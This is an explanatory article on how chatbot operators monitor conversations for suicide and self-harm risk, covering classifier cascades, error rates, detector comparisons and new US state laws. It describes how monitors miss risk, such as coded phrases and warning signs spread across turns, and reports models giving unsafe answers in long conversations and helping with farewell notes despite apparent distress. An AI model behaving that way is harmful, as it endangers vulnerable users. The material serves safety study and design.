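# Real-time monitoring, intervention triggers and escalation in chatbot systems

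## How a chatbot is monitored while it talks

In real-time monitoring, separate software checks a chatbot conversation as it happens for signs that someone is in danger. For consumer chatbots, the main dangers are suicide, self-harm and violence towards others. When the software finds such signs, the system may show the user a crisis hotline, change how the chatbot answers, or pass the conversation to a human reviewer. The operator, the company that makes the chatbot available to users, sets this up, and a growing number of American states now legally require it to.

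A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the conversation so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so a 150-word reply takes roughly 200 rounds. A classifier only assigns a text to a category, such as "self-harm risk" or "no risk", usually by computing a score. Most monitors, the components that check a conversation for signs of risk, are classifiers. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes the suicide and self-harm classifier on its website as a small AI model that scans active conversations.

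### One message through the system

Suppose someone using a companion chatbot, a product built for continuing personal conversation, types, "Got my results. Failed again. Honestly everyone would be better off without me." This message and the scores below are invented, since operators seldom publish real scores. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the safeguards that AI providers document, includes a moderation model whose provider publishes its categories but not its thresholds.

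The message first goes to an input check, where a small, fast classifier scores it 0.64 for self-harm risk. The operator has set the threshold for flagging a message at 0.30, low enough to miss few real cases. Because this low threshold also flags many harmless messages, a slower, more capable model reviews each flagged message. It has to distinguish a remark like this one from hyperbole ("I'll die if I fail again") or a memory of a bad year long ago, and here it confirms the flag. This two-stage arrangement is called a cascade. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that ChatGPT uses one for self-harm, and *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes one in Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI.

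The chatbot may start writing its reply before a safety check finishes. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that run alongside the conversation, and OpenAI sometimes runs its slower check in the background so that the user does not have to wait. A more cautious operator would hold the reply until the check finishes. If the result comes early enough, the system can still use it to shape the answer, for example by adding instructions to the model's prompt.

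Output checks screen the model's replies. For our invented user, a dangerous reply might be one that simply agrees with what the user says. Some checks run on the finished reply, while others score the text as it is generated. Scoring during generation allows the system to cut off a bad answer mid-sentence, but the classifier has to judge an incomplete answer. OpenAI has fitted some of its 2026 models with classifiers that monitor the model itself in sensitive domains and can stop an unsafe answer during generation.

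The user now sees a notice next to the reply. Anthropic shows a banner with helplines for the user's region, which it gets from ThroughLine, an organisation that maintains a directory of crisis services. A message that points the user to a hotline, text line or emergency service is called a crisis referral.

The system also writes a log entry with the time, both scores, the threshold in force, the monitor's version and the notice that appeared. The operator needs these records, if only to compile totals. *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, Hanson's article for the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that most of the state laws that require detection also require reports, typically of aggregate referral figures. The entry is also sensitive because a flag is in effect a guess about someone's mental health, and Hanson points out that some state privacy laws heavily restrict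 the processing of such inferences.

The last stage is the queue for human review, which differs considerably between products. Anthropic's staff rank and queue cases for review, according to the company's undated *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*. But for a flagged conversation, Anthropic's published suicide protocol provides only for the banner and continued support from Claude. Separate internal procedures cover concerns that arrive by other routes, such as a user's report. At OpenAI, the case might reach a reviewer if the account belonged to a teenager with a linked parent, because trained staff help decide whether to alert the parent (*Our commitment to community safety*, 2026). If the user had threatened someone else, the conversation would have gone to a small specialist team, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). If an adult writes what our user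 wrote, there may well be no human review.

Designs also differ in their stages. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a framework for small language models, adds two steps between the input and output checks, one to classify what the user wants and one to retrieve knowledge for the answer.

### Training, monitoring, moderation and escalation

A chatbot can show a hotline number because the model wrote it or because a classifier triggered it. ChatGPT refers Americans to the 988 crisis line because OpenAI trained the model to do so; OpenAI describes this logic as "built into model behavior". The banner on Claude.ai appears when a classifier fires, regardless of what the model writes. Users cannot tell which mechanism produced the number, but the two fail for different reasons and need different fixes.

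Monitoring checks a user's conversation while the system can still change its course. Training takes place before release, when that conversation hasn't happened yet. Anthropic collects people's judgements of how Claude should act and rewards the model for answers that fit them, a technique called reinforcement learning. This gives the model a general tendency to respond well to distress.

Moderation after the fact deals with records and accounts. According to OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, the company acts on automated detection and user reports, may issue a warning or close an account, and hears appeals. Moderation usually checks whether someone broke the operator's rules. Our hypothetical user broke none, and a review next week would be too late to help them.

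Escalation means passing a case to someone with more authority or context, such as a reviewer, a relative, a clinician or the police. A crisis banner does not count, because only the user sees it. Clinical researchers also use the word for what the chatbot writes. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) report "proper escalation" when the chatbot gives a proportionate reply that asks about safety and offers suitable crisis resources, whether or not anyone else learns of the case.

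The confusion arises partly because one piece of software can serve several of these purposes. Anthropic, for instance, uses harmful outputs found by its detection systems to adjust how it trains later models.

### Why the monitor is separate

OpenAI justifies having a second system that looks for distress, even if the model already responds well to it, as "defense in depth." Its reasoning is that any one layer will sometimes fail, so there should be another behind it.

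Training has failed most visibly in long conversations. A model may correctly name a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, then give an answer it should have withheld many messages later. OpenAI acknowledged this in August 2025 and said that parts of the safety training may degrade as the conversation grows. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that carried clear risk but in only 86% of longer scenarios, though the longer scenarios were probably harder in other ways too. The weakness has since shrunk. By October 2025, OpenAI put the reliability of its latest models above 95% on a set of difficult long conversations, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

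A separate monitor also makes different mistakes from the chatbot it watches. Ash's classifier has no access to the chatbot's internal state or replies. In an audit of 20,000 real conversations, Stamatis and colleagues found 80 involving suicidal thoughts or self-injury that the classifier had missed. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. In one, the user had devised a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and how close it was, which the chatbot understood but the classifier missed. This is good evidence that two layers are better than one, but the clinicians reviewed only what the classifier had missed, so the audit doesn't measure how often the classifier caught a conversation that the chatbot was handling badly.

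The best evidence on whether a monitor's intervention improves a chatbot's replies comes from an experiment at Sword Health, a digital health company. Areias and colleagues had a language model play patients, with profiles drawn from real mental health posts, in conversations with two ordinary chat models. When an external monitor confirmed a risk, they split the conversation into two branches. In one, the monitor gave the chat model a clinical protocol, and in the other, the conversation continued without intervention. Psychologists who did not know there were two conditions then judged the replies. With the protocol, the estimated chance of a proper response rose from 62.9% to 88.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5-chat and from 28.3% to 87.5% for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model.

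These gains are large, but the evidence has limits. The company tested its own product on simulated patients, the psychologists agreed only moderately about which replies were proper, and the uncertainty range for GPT-5-chat runs from 7 to 50 percentage points. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of noticing the risk from the effect of telling the model what to do about it. A chat model given the same protocol in its instructions from the start might have closed some of the gap.

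Operators also have practical reasons to use a monitor. They can change a threshold in an afternoon, and a monitor that works from a written policy can switch to a new version faster than a classifier can be retrained. OpenAI uses its own monitor this way. A monitor also produces flags that people can count. Stamatis and colleagues nonetheless warn against making it the primary defence, because every added layer introduces its own errors.

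### Counting a monitor's errors

Those errors come in two kinds. A false positive is a harmless case that the monitor flags, and a false negative is a risky case that it misses. Stamatis and colleagues counted both. They drew 600 of their conversations at random and had clinicians label each one for suicidal thoughts or self-injury without seeing any software's results. They then compared these labels with those of an LLM judge, a language model that assesses a conversation against written criteria. The judge assessed each conversation four times, and three flags out of four counted as positive. It audits finished conversations and is separate from Ash's live monitor, but errors are counted the same way for both.

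| | Clinicians found risk | Clinicians found no risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge flagged** | 6 (true positives) | 5 (false positives) | 11 |
| **Judge did not flag** | 0 (false negatives) | 589 (true negatives) | 589 |
| **Total** | 6 | 594 | 600 |

Sensitivity is the share of risky cases that the monitor flags, in this sample 6 of 6, or 100%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it doesn't flag, here 589 of 594, or 99.2%. The base rate is the share of all cases the monitor reads that are risky, here 6 of 600, or 1%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, here 6 of 11, or 54.5%.

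The perfect sensitivity deserves little weight, because six cases are compatible with a true figure as low as 54%. The last number is the one that surprises people. A judge that clears 99% of harmless conversations is still wrong almost every second time it raises a flag, simply because harmless conversations are so much more numerous. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

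The base rate can outweigh the other terms in that formula. Areias and colleagues tested the Sword Health monitor on a collection in which about two thirds of the conversations were risky. It had a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.85, and 92% of its flags were right. If the same monitor screened 10,000 conversations with Ash's base rate of 1%, it would catch 92 of the 100 risky ones and flag 1,485 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about 6% of its flags would be right.

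Flags are even less likely to be correct on general-purpose chatbots. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reports 800 million weekly users, so the second share is 1.2 million people. If we generously assume that a monitor scored single messages as accurately as the Ash judge scored whole conversations, a million messages would produce 500 correct flags and about 8,400 false ones.

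How much a false positive matters depends on what the system does next. A needless banner is a small annoyance, but a needless flag sent to a person takes up that person's time. In Stamatis and colleagues' first batch of 10,000 conversations, one flag out of four was enough to send a case towards clinical review, and the judge flagged 576. The clinicians could not keep up with that many, so the researchers required three flags out of four for the next batch, and 224 conversations met that threshold.

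### From voluntary safeguard to legal duty

Operators built the early versions of these systems voluntarily. That began to change in 2024, when families sued over the deaths of young users. The suits against OpenAI and Character.ai, a companion chatbot company, allege that minors harmed themselves or died by suicide after conversations with chatbots. By 2026, according to OpenAI, a court had coordinated a number of the mental health cases over ChatGPT in a single California proceeding.

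Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026, according to the lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). All twelve laws require a procedure for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to help, and most prohibit offering a chatbot in the state without one. The New York, California and Hawaii laws were already in force by that September, and the other nine were due to take effect in 2027. In late October, New York also restricted how chatbots may behave towards children, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

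## What the laws require operators to build

Most of what California requires of a monitoring system is in one sentence of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to anyone "unless the operator maintains a protocol" to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol, in practice a written procedure, must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service if they express any of the three. The operator must also publish details of the protocol online.

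To comply with SB 243, an operator needs a way to stop the chatbot from producing the forbidden content, either through training or with an output check. It also needs to recognise when a user expresses suicidal thoughts and trigger the notice. From July 2027 it must report how many notices it issued each year, so it needs to count them. The law doesn't require a separate monitor. An operator could argue that a model trained to give the hotline number already provides the notice, though the operator would still have to count those replies.

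The word "detect" appears only in the reporting section, which requires operators to describe their protocols to "detect, remove, and respond to instances of suicidal ideation by users". The phrase suits posts on a social network better than a private conversation, where it is hard to see what an operator would remove.

SB 243's referral duty covers users of every age, but the law doesn't require an operator to have a person review the case or to contact a relative.

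The definition of a companion chatbot covers an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. It leaves out bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, most voice-controlled speakers, and video game characters that can't discuss subjects like mental health. The operator is whoever makes the platform available to someone in California, so a start-up that rents its model from a larger company must itself comply.

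Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law has no civil penalties (Lisson, Feinstein and Floyd, 2026, *SB 243*), so its enforcement depends largely on injured people suing.

SB 243 also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but Lisson and colleagues note that the law doesn't specify which methods are suitable. The requirement is in the reporting section, so an operator might argue that it applies only to the annual figures and not to the live monitor. The phrase appears in California's, Hawaii's and Oregon's laws, and Colorado's proposed rules define it as a term from that state's act, although Tobey and colleagues attribute it to Hawaii alone among the twelve state laws.

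### What other states add

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), which takes effect in 2027, requires operators to have a protocol for using evidence-based methods to detect suicidal or self-harm "ideation or intent" in what users write. Referrals must include contact details and a link for the 988 crisis line. For users the operator identifies as under 25, the chatbot may offer a youth peer-support line instead.

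Oregon also requires operators to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to establish how the chatbot will provide "additional intervention" if a user continues to express such thoughts after the referral. The system must therefore record that it has already shown the referral. The law sets no time limit, so a user who receives the referral on Monday and expresses similar thoughts in a new chat on Friday has arguably continued.

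Tobey and colleagues list Oregon, Colorado and Georgia as the states that require escalation procedures for users with repeated or severe crisis indicators. In Oregon, the chatbot provides the additional intervention, and the law doesn't require a human to see the case. Colorado's proposed rules mention human review only as something an operator could describe in its protocol. China's draft measures on human-like AI services, which regulators published in December 2025, do include human takeover and emergency contacts.

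Several states extend the protocol beyond suicide and self-harm to severe emotional crises, violence to others or eating disorders. Washington's law includes eating disorders, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. For each added harm, the operator needs a new classifier label, examples to train and test on, a threshold and a suitable place to send people, since a suicide hotline is a poor referral for someone threatening a neighbour.

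Connecticut instead bars operators from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, Tobey and colleagues report. California's legislature passed a similar bill, AB 1064, in 2025. It would have kept minors from any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of behaviour such as encouraging self-harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026).

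Under a capability test, whether an output check helps the operator depends on what "the bot" means. Suppose the check blocks a harmful reply 999 times in 1,000. If "the bot" means the whole product, the operator can argue that the remaining failure was too rare to foresee. The check doesn't help the operator if the term means the model alone, because a language model can produce almost any text if a user pushes hard enough.

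Operators can expect more variation in what the laws require. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states.

### Stricter rules for children

Newsom signed California's second chatbot law, SB 1119, on September 10, 2026. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents have sued OpenAI. The law keeps the SB 243 protocol for everyone and adds a more detailed one for children. Most of the new duties begin in July 2027, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026).

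Under the text that CalMatters (2026) publishes, operators can either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. An operator that bars children avoids most of the law's requirements, but must still check ages and explain publicly how it does so.

The children's protocol must provide timely support within the service and a clear referral. If the operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must also take at least one of two steps. It can notify the parent if the accounts are linked and the message wouldn't put the child at risk of serious harm, or it can give the child a streamlined way to connect with 988 or an equivalent helpline.

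An operator can therefore comply by providing a well-placed button, even when a child has a linked parent. *A Victory for Children*, from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, a sponsor of the bill, describes a stronger duty, listing "notice to a parent" among the requirements when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm. The bill is firmer after harm has occurred, requiring an operator to notify a parent where practicable if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot.

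The bill was stricter in June. According to the Assembly committee, linked parents would have received a notification by default within 12 hours if the account showed a "substantial risk" of any covered harm, including financial harm. That would have produced far more alerts, many of them about matters other than crises.

SB 1119 also leaves the operator to judge whether a threat is credible and imminent, without specifying who makes that decision or how quickly. A monitor that only sorts messages into "risk" and "no risk" can't distinguish credible and imminent threats from other risks. An operator with such a monitor might never make the determination, and so never be required to take the extra step. A court could treat that as a defective protocol, but the text doesn't settle whether it is one.

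Public prosecutors can sue for up to $5,000 per affected child for negligent violations and up to $15,000 for intentional ones. Children who suffer actual harm, or parents acting on their behalf, can also sue, but without the $1,000 minimum in damages that SB 243 provides.

New York's existing law requires detection and referral but, as Tobey and colleagues note, has no heightened duties for minors. S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, adds them. It restricts twelve categories of chatbot features for users under 18, according to Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*. These include promotion of self-harm, simulated emotions, flattery, encouragement of secrecy and unsolicited emotional questions. The law applies to features that produce such behaviour "at any point" in an interaction, so a single bad reply might be a violation. Operators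 may therefore need to check every reply to a minor before it appears.

### Colorado tries to define the terms

Colorado's act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It didn't require the attorney general to write rules, but the office decided that operators needed them, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The office released its first proposal on August 11, 2026.

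The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) defines an evidence-based method as one that researchers have validated and tested for reliability, validity, sensitivity and specificity. Its examples are mostly clinical questionnaires, such as the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale and the ninth item of the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire. These rely on answers to set questions, whereas a chatbot monitor usually has to assess unprompted remarks.

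The list of examples is not exhaustive, so an operator could instead validate a classifier against clinicians' judgements. But the draft sets no minimum score, and even a classifier that scores well can raise mostly false alarms where risky conversations are rare. The Sword Health monitor would have this problem, yet it could arguably meet Colorado's definition.

The draft also defines "repeated or severe crisis indicators", which trigger escalation. They are signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm risk that either recur throughout a user's interactions with the service or show a heightened risk under an evidence-based method. "Repeated" covers the user's whole history with the service, so a monitor that starts afresh with each conversation is not enough. Because either condition is sufficient, someone who often makes mild, weary remarks could qualify, as could someone who describes a plan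 once.

The most useful part for an engineer is a list of what an operator's description of its protocol might cover. It includes the thresholds for human review, the treatment of ambiguous signs, risk that builds up over many conversations, how the system distinguishes real danger from figurative language, and any case in which the system detects a risk but offers no crisis resource and involves no human. An operator can leave out some of these examples if the department can still understand and evaluate its protocol.

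The department revised the draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. The US Chamber of Commerce objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that the final rules will arrive shortly before they take effect. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber wants either a binding version of that promise or a delay of at least twelve months. EPIC, a privacy group, joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in asking for stronger rules.

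### Duties that conflict

State laws may impose conflicting duties on an operator that serves several states, most obviously over memory. Colorado's draft requires operators to attend to recurring signs. SB 1119 requires a chatbot's long-term memory to be off by default for children, but exempts information needed to keep the child safe. New York's S9051B restricts the use of what a minor disclosed about their health or well-being more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session. Brinsa relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and the chatbot may be barred from using it the next day to warn them about a candy bar. The same restriction could apply to a record of suicidal thoughts from the previous week. Operators might argue that a separate monitor's records aren't part of the companion's memory, but this is untested.

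New York's restriction on unsolicited emotional questions also makes follow-up difficult. If a teenager writes about wanting to die, a question about their safety is a direct response to what they wrote, but a message the next day asking how they feel looks more like the kind of question the state restricts.

An operator might also want to use one of Colorado's questionnaires in the chat. It would have to be careful in California, where SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to stop most chatbots from attempting to diagnose or treat a child's mental health. Screening isn't diagnosis, but a child answering scored questions about suicide may not see the difference.

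### The wording as a specification

The table matches phrases from these laws with the components they imply. Most of the gaps are numbers or time limits that an engineer would have to choose.

| Phrase | Component it implies | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| "maintains a protocol" (SB 243) | A written procedure, in place before the chatbot goes live | How well the procedure has to work |
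| "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm" (SB 243) | Detection of what users write, linked to a crisis notice | Whether hints, fiction and past events count |
| "evidence-based methods" (California, Oregon, Hawaii, Colorado) | A monitor with published or documented test results | The minimum accuracy, and the kind of conversations to test on |
| "continues to express" (Oregon) | A record of earlier referrals | How long the record must last |
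| "clinical best practices and expertise" (Oregon) | A second response, designed with clinicians | Which practices, and whether a human takes part |
| "repeated or severe crisis indicators" (Colorado) | A history for each user and a severity score | How many signs, over what period |
| "credible and imminent threat" (SB 1119) | A second, stricter threshold, then a parental alert or helpline button | Who decides, and how fast |
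| "is capable of" (Connecticut) | Testing before release, plus output checks | How rare a failure must be before it stops being foreseeable |
| "at any point" (New York, S9051B) | A check on every reply to a minor | Whether one slip is a violation |

### Three hard cases

Someone might use a general assistant for spreadsheets at work and talk to it at night about being lonely. In California, the assistant probably counts as a companion chatbot if it can recall earlier conversations, because the definition depends on capability. Eichen and Leong expect the law to cover some general-purpose products for this reason. The exception for productivity tools wouldn't apply, because it covers only bots used solely for productivity. Colorado's definition is broader. It covers publicly accessible AI that primarily simulates human conversation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational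 Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026).

Oregon's definition is narrower. It covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship by retaining information, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and sustaining a personal dialogue, and a system must do all three. An assistant that discusses loneliness only when the user brings it up may fall outside the law, however much the user relies on it. A national operator will probably find it easier to show all Oregonians the same notice as everyone else than to work out which Oregonians don't need to see it.

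The novelist wants help with a scene in which a character considers suicide. The character's thoughts aren't the user's, so a referral seems unnecessary under any of these laws. The scene itself is harder to judge. SB 243 requires a protocol for preventing suicide "content", with no exception for fiction, and read literally, it would cover much serious literature. Oregon's protocol has to stop only content that encourages suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm in the user, and SB 1119 similarly concerns statements that promote them. This narrower wording is better because it lets an operator help with the scene and still refuse when a supposed story becomes a request for encouragement.

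If a user mentions in passing that they attempted suicide ten years ago and are now well, Oregon's law probably requires nothing, since the remark expresses neither ideation nor intent. SB 243 might require a referral, because its trigger includes expressing "suicide, or self-harm" as well as suicidal ideation. Colorado's recommended questionnaires would give different results. The PHQ-9 covers only the previous two weeks, so it would miss the old attempt. The Ask Suicide-Screening Questions include whether the person has ever tried to kill themselves, and a yes makes the screen positive.

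California operators have a reason to show the notice in all of these cases, because SB 243 does not penalize a needless referral and a missed one could lead to a lawsuit. Operators can be expected to set a low threshold and show the notice often, including to people who have said they are fine.

### Having a protocol and getting a result

A law can require an operator to have a sound procedure or to prevent a bad outcome. SB 243 and the Oregon law mostly require a procedure, so an operator with a real protocol has done much of what they require, even if the monitor misses someone. Connecticut's capability test and New York's S9051B are closer to requiring an outcome. Much of SB 1119 falls in between, requiring operators to take "reasonable measures".

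It isn't always clear whether a detection failure breaks the law. Suppose an operator has a good protocol, but its monitor misses a message and no referral appears. On one reading of SB 243, the operator complied by maintaining a protocol. On another, providing the notification is part of the duty, so each missed referral is a violation worth at least $1,000 to an injured user. In *Oregon SB 1546*, the law firm Baker Botts argues that the right to sue for fixed damages moves companies from "monitor and respond" to "prevent or pay", and suggests checking contracts for who bears the cost of detection failures. That may overstate the Oregon law, since a plaintiff must still show that a violation caused an injury. But companies that expect to be sued over missed messages will design for that risk.

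An earlier version of SB 1119 would have imposed a duty to ensure that a chatbot "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of covered harm to a minor, according to the bill's digests on CalMatters. The enacted text has no such general duty and relies on risk assessments, protocols, reasonable measures and independent audits.

The main argument for requiring a procedure is that every monitor makes errors. A monitor with a sensitivity of 0.92 misses eight of every hundred risky conversations. If each miss broke the law, no operator could comply, and operators would be safest flagging nearly everything or shutting out the people most likely to need help. Regulators can also inspect a procedure before anyone comes to harm.

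A procedure can look thorough in writing and still be useless in practice. Brinsa argues that a regulator who reads a policy against flattering children learns very little about what the chatbot told a particular child last night. *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (Wilson, 2026) reports that parents there think phrases such as "technically feasible" and "reasonable measures" leave too much to the technology. The campaign group Healthier Colorado (2026) disagrees about "technically feasible", which it says depends only on what a system can do, regardless of cost. Colorado's draft rules apply that phrase to sexual content rather than crisis detection, but the same argument would arise over any monitor that an operator called too expensive.

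Each side has a point about a different part of the system. An operator controls what its chatbot writes and can keep a record of every word, so it is fair to hold the operator responsible for a reply that encourages a child to self-harm. But nobody can observe what a user is thinking, and even clinicians disagree about what a message reveals. For detection, a duty to run a tested procedure therefore makes more sense than a duty never to miss a user at risk, provided that someone checks the test results. Existing laws roughly follow this division. Connecticut's and New York's strictest rules concern the chatbot's own behaviour, while the states' detection duties require protocols. However, none of SB 243, SB 1119, Oregon's law and Colorado's August draft specifies what share of people at risk a monitor has to find.

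## How monitors detect risk in a conversation

State laws largely leave operators to choose how they detect suicidal thoughts. The choice matters most when the words of a message and its meaning diverge, as in these four invented examples:

- a metaphor: "This commute is killing me."
- dark humour: "One more meeting about fonts and I'll kill myself lol."
- past ideation: "I was suicidal at 19. So glad I got help."
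- an indirect disclosure: "Found the dog a new home and gave my records away. Feeling really calm now."

Only the dog owner may be in danger today. People sometimes put their affairs in order before a suicide attempt, but the owner's message contains no alarming words, and someone moving abroad could also have written it.

### Four kinds of text detector

The simplest detector is a keyword list. Software flags any message that contains a word or phrase on the list. This takes almost no time, and anyone can see why the software flagged a message. A list catches "I want to kill myself" but misses the dog owner's message. It also flags the joke about fonts and, if it includes "suicidal", the message from the person who got help at 19.

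People can also avoid the listed words on purpose. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), a study of harmful teenage videos on the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kwai, found coded expressions in the text of at least 11% of 1,755 videos. Many were everyday phrases such as "roller skating". The study covered videos, not chats, but a keyword list would miss such expressions in both.

The next step up is a classifier built on embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. "Everyone would be better off without me" and "my family won't miss me" share only one word, but their embeddings should be close together. A small classifier learns from labelled examples which embeddings tend to indicate risk. Ash, the mental health chatbot from the first section, uses an embeddings-based model to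 pick out messages for a slower check. Because one set of numbers represents the whole message, the topic can outweigh tense and tone. For example, the embedding of "I was suicidal at 19" may be very close to that of "I am suicidal".

A fine-tuned language model is an existing model that developers train further on labelled examples until it reliably outputs a risk category. It can learn that "was" and "lol" change the meaning of a sentence if the examples include enough such cases. However, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns that depression, relationship problems and hopelessness are so common in the suicidal examples that a classifier may rely on them too heavily and ignore the context. Such a model might flag a student who feels hopeless about calculus after a break-up but fail to flag the calm dog owner.

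An LLM judge needs no special training, because the operator writes the criteria into its prompt. The criteria can exclude jokes and past episodes that show no signs of current risk. Of the four detectors, a judge has the best chance of recognizing the risk in the dog owner example, but it may notice a detail without seeing what it implies. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined the written reasoning that some chatbots produce before they reply. When a simulated teenager's opening message contained a warning sign, the chatbots treated it as a safety concern in their reasoning 69% of the time. In nearly all the other cases, they mentioned the detail but didn't connect it to any risk. The study tested chatbots rather than judges, but both use the same kind of model.

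Operators can also use activation probes, which read the chatbot model's internal states instead of its text, mainly to save computing.

*Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) compared several approaches on 516 posts from the Reddit forum r/SuicideWatch. A psychiatrist had sorted the posts into four levels: mentions of suicide without personal risk, passive thoughts or serious distress, active thoughts with signs of planning or urgency, and a past or imminent attempt. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with positive predictive value and run from 0 to 1. The four-level score averages the four levels with equal weight.

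| Detector | Telling the four levels apart | Separating the two higher levels from the two lower |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Word frequencies | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Embeddings (MentalBERT) | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| LLM judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.56 | 0.84 |

For the coarse split, counting words worked as well as any other method. The judge was better only at grading severity, which operators need to do if they must recognise "severe" indicators in Colorado or a "credible and imminent threat" in California. OpenAI's moderation service, a ready-made classifier that returns scores for categories such as self-harm, tended to overrate severity. It put 69 of the 123 posts with active thoughts into the top level, along with 21 of the 54 with passive thoughts. Every method did worst on the passive level, and the word-frequency model never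 assigned a post to it.

Using a larger model or asking for reasoning didn't reliably help. Two larger models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, scored 0.52 and 0.51 on the four levels. When the researchers asked Haiku to reason before answering, its score on these long, rambling posts fell to 0.44, although its accuracy on a separate set of single sentences rose from 72% to 77%.

The judge had an advantage in this test because the psychiatrist who labelled the posts also wrote its prompt. Every post came from a suicide forum, so the results don't show how often any of these detectors would flag an everyday complaint, such as one about a commute.

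### A message, a conversation or a person

Operators must also decide how much text a monitor reads at once. Scoring each message separately takes little compute, but the monitor can't interpret "Yes. Tonight." without the question that came before. Rereading the whole conversation after every message solves that problem but takes more compute with each turn. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) scored each exchange separately, partly because including the earlier context would have required many more long calls to the judge. Its average scores closely tracked those for whole conversations, but an average can hide errors on individual exchanges whose meaning depends on earlier messages.

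Some risk is visible only as a pattern. Poor sleep, missed meals and cancelled plans are ordinary on their own, but together they may be cause for concern. Clinicians can also miss risk at a single meeting. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk.

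Peart and colleagues tested whether chatbots notice such patterns. They scripted a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend and cooking with what is in the cupboard. They added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, such as "sorry slow, not sleeping well". In one version, all five signs appeared in the final message. In the other, they appeared one at a time, every fifth turn. Mental health support workers specified the response they expected, from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside.

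GPT-5.5 met that standard in 59% of conversations when the signs appeared together and in 3% when they were spread out. Claude Opus 5 met it in 97% and 87%. Three of the other four models also fell to between 3% and 6% when the signs were spread out. The standard was demanding, and GPT-5.5 still suggested some kind of support in 71% of the spread-out conversations. But the support workers expected almost the same response in both versions, so the fall is hard to justify.

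The researchers ran the models without the operators' classifiers, so the results show the shortcomings a monitor would have to make up for. A monitor that scores single messages would probably do this poorly, because the researchers wrote each sign to fall short of a crisis on its own. Operators also have little legal reason to look for these patterns. Many of the simulated users expressed no suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Peart and colleagues point out that California's and New York's companion chatbot laws are limited to such expressions.

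A request for help with a task can also mask a user's distress. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations and found that most models were too willing to help with farewell notes and similar requests when the user's distress should have been apparent.

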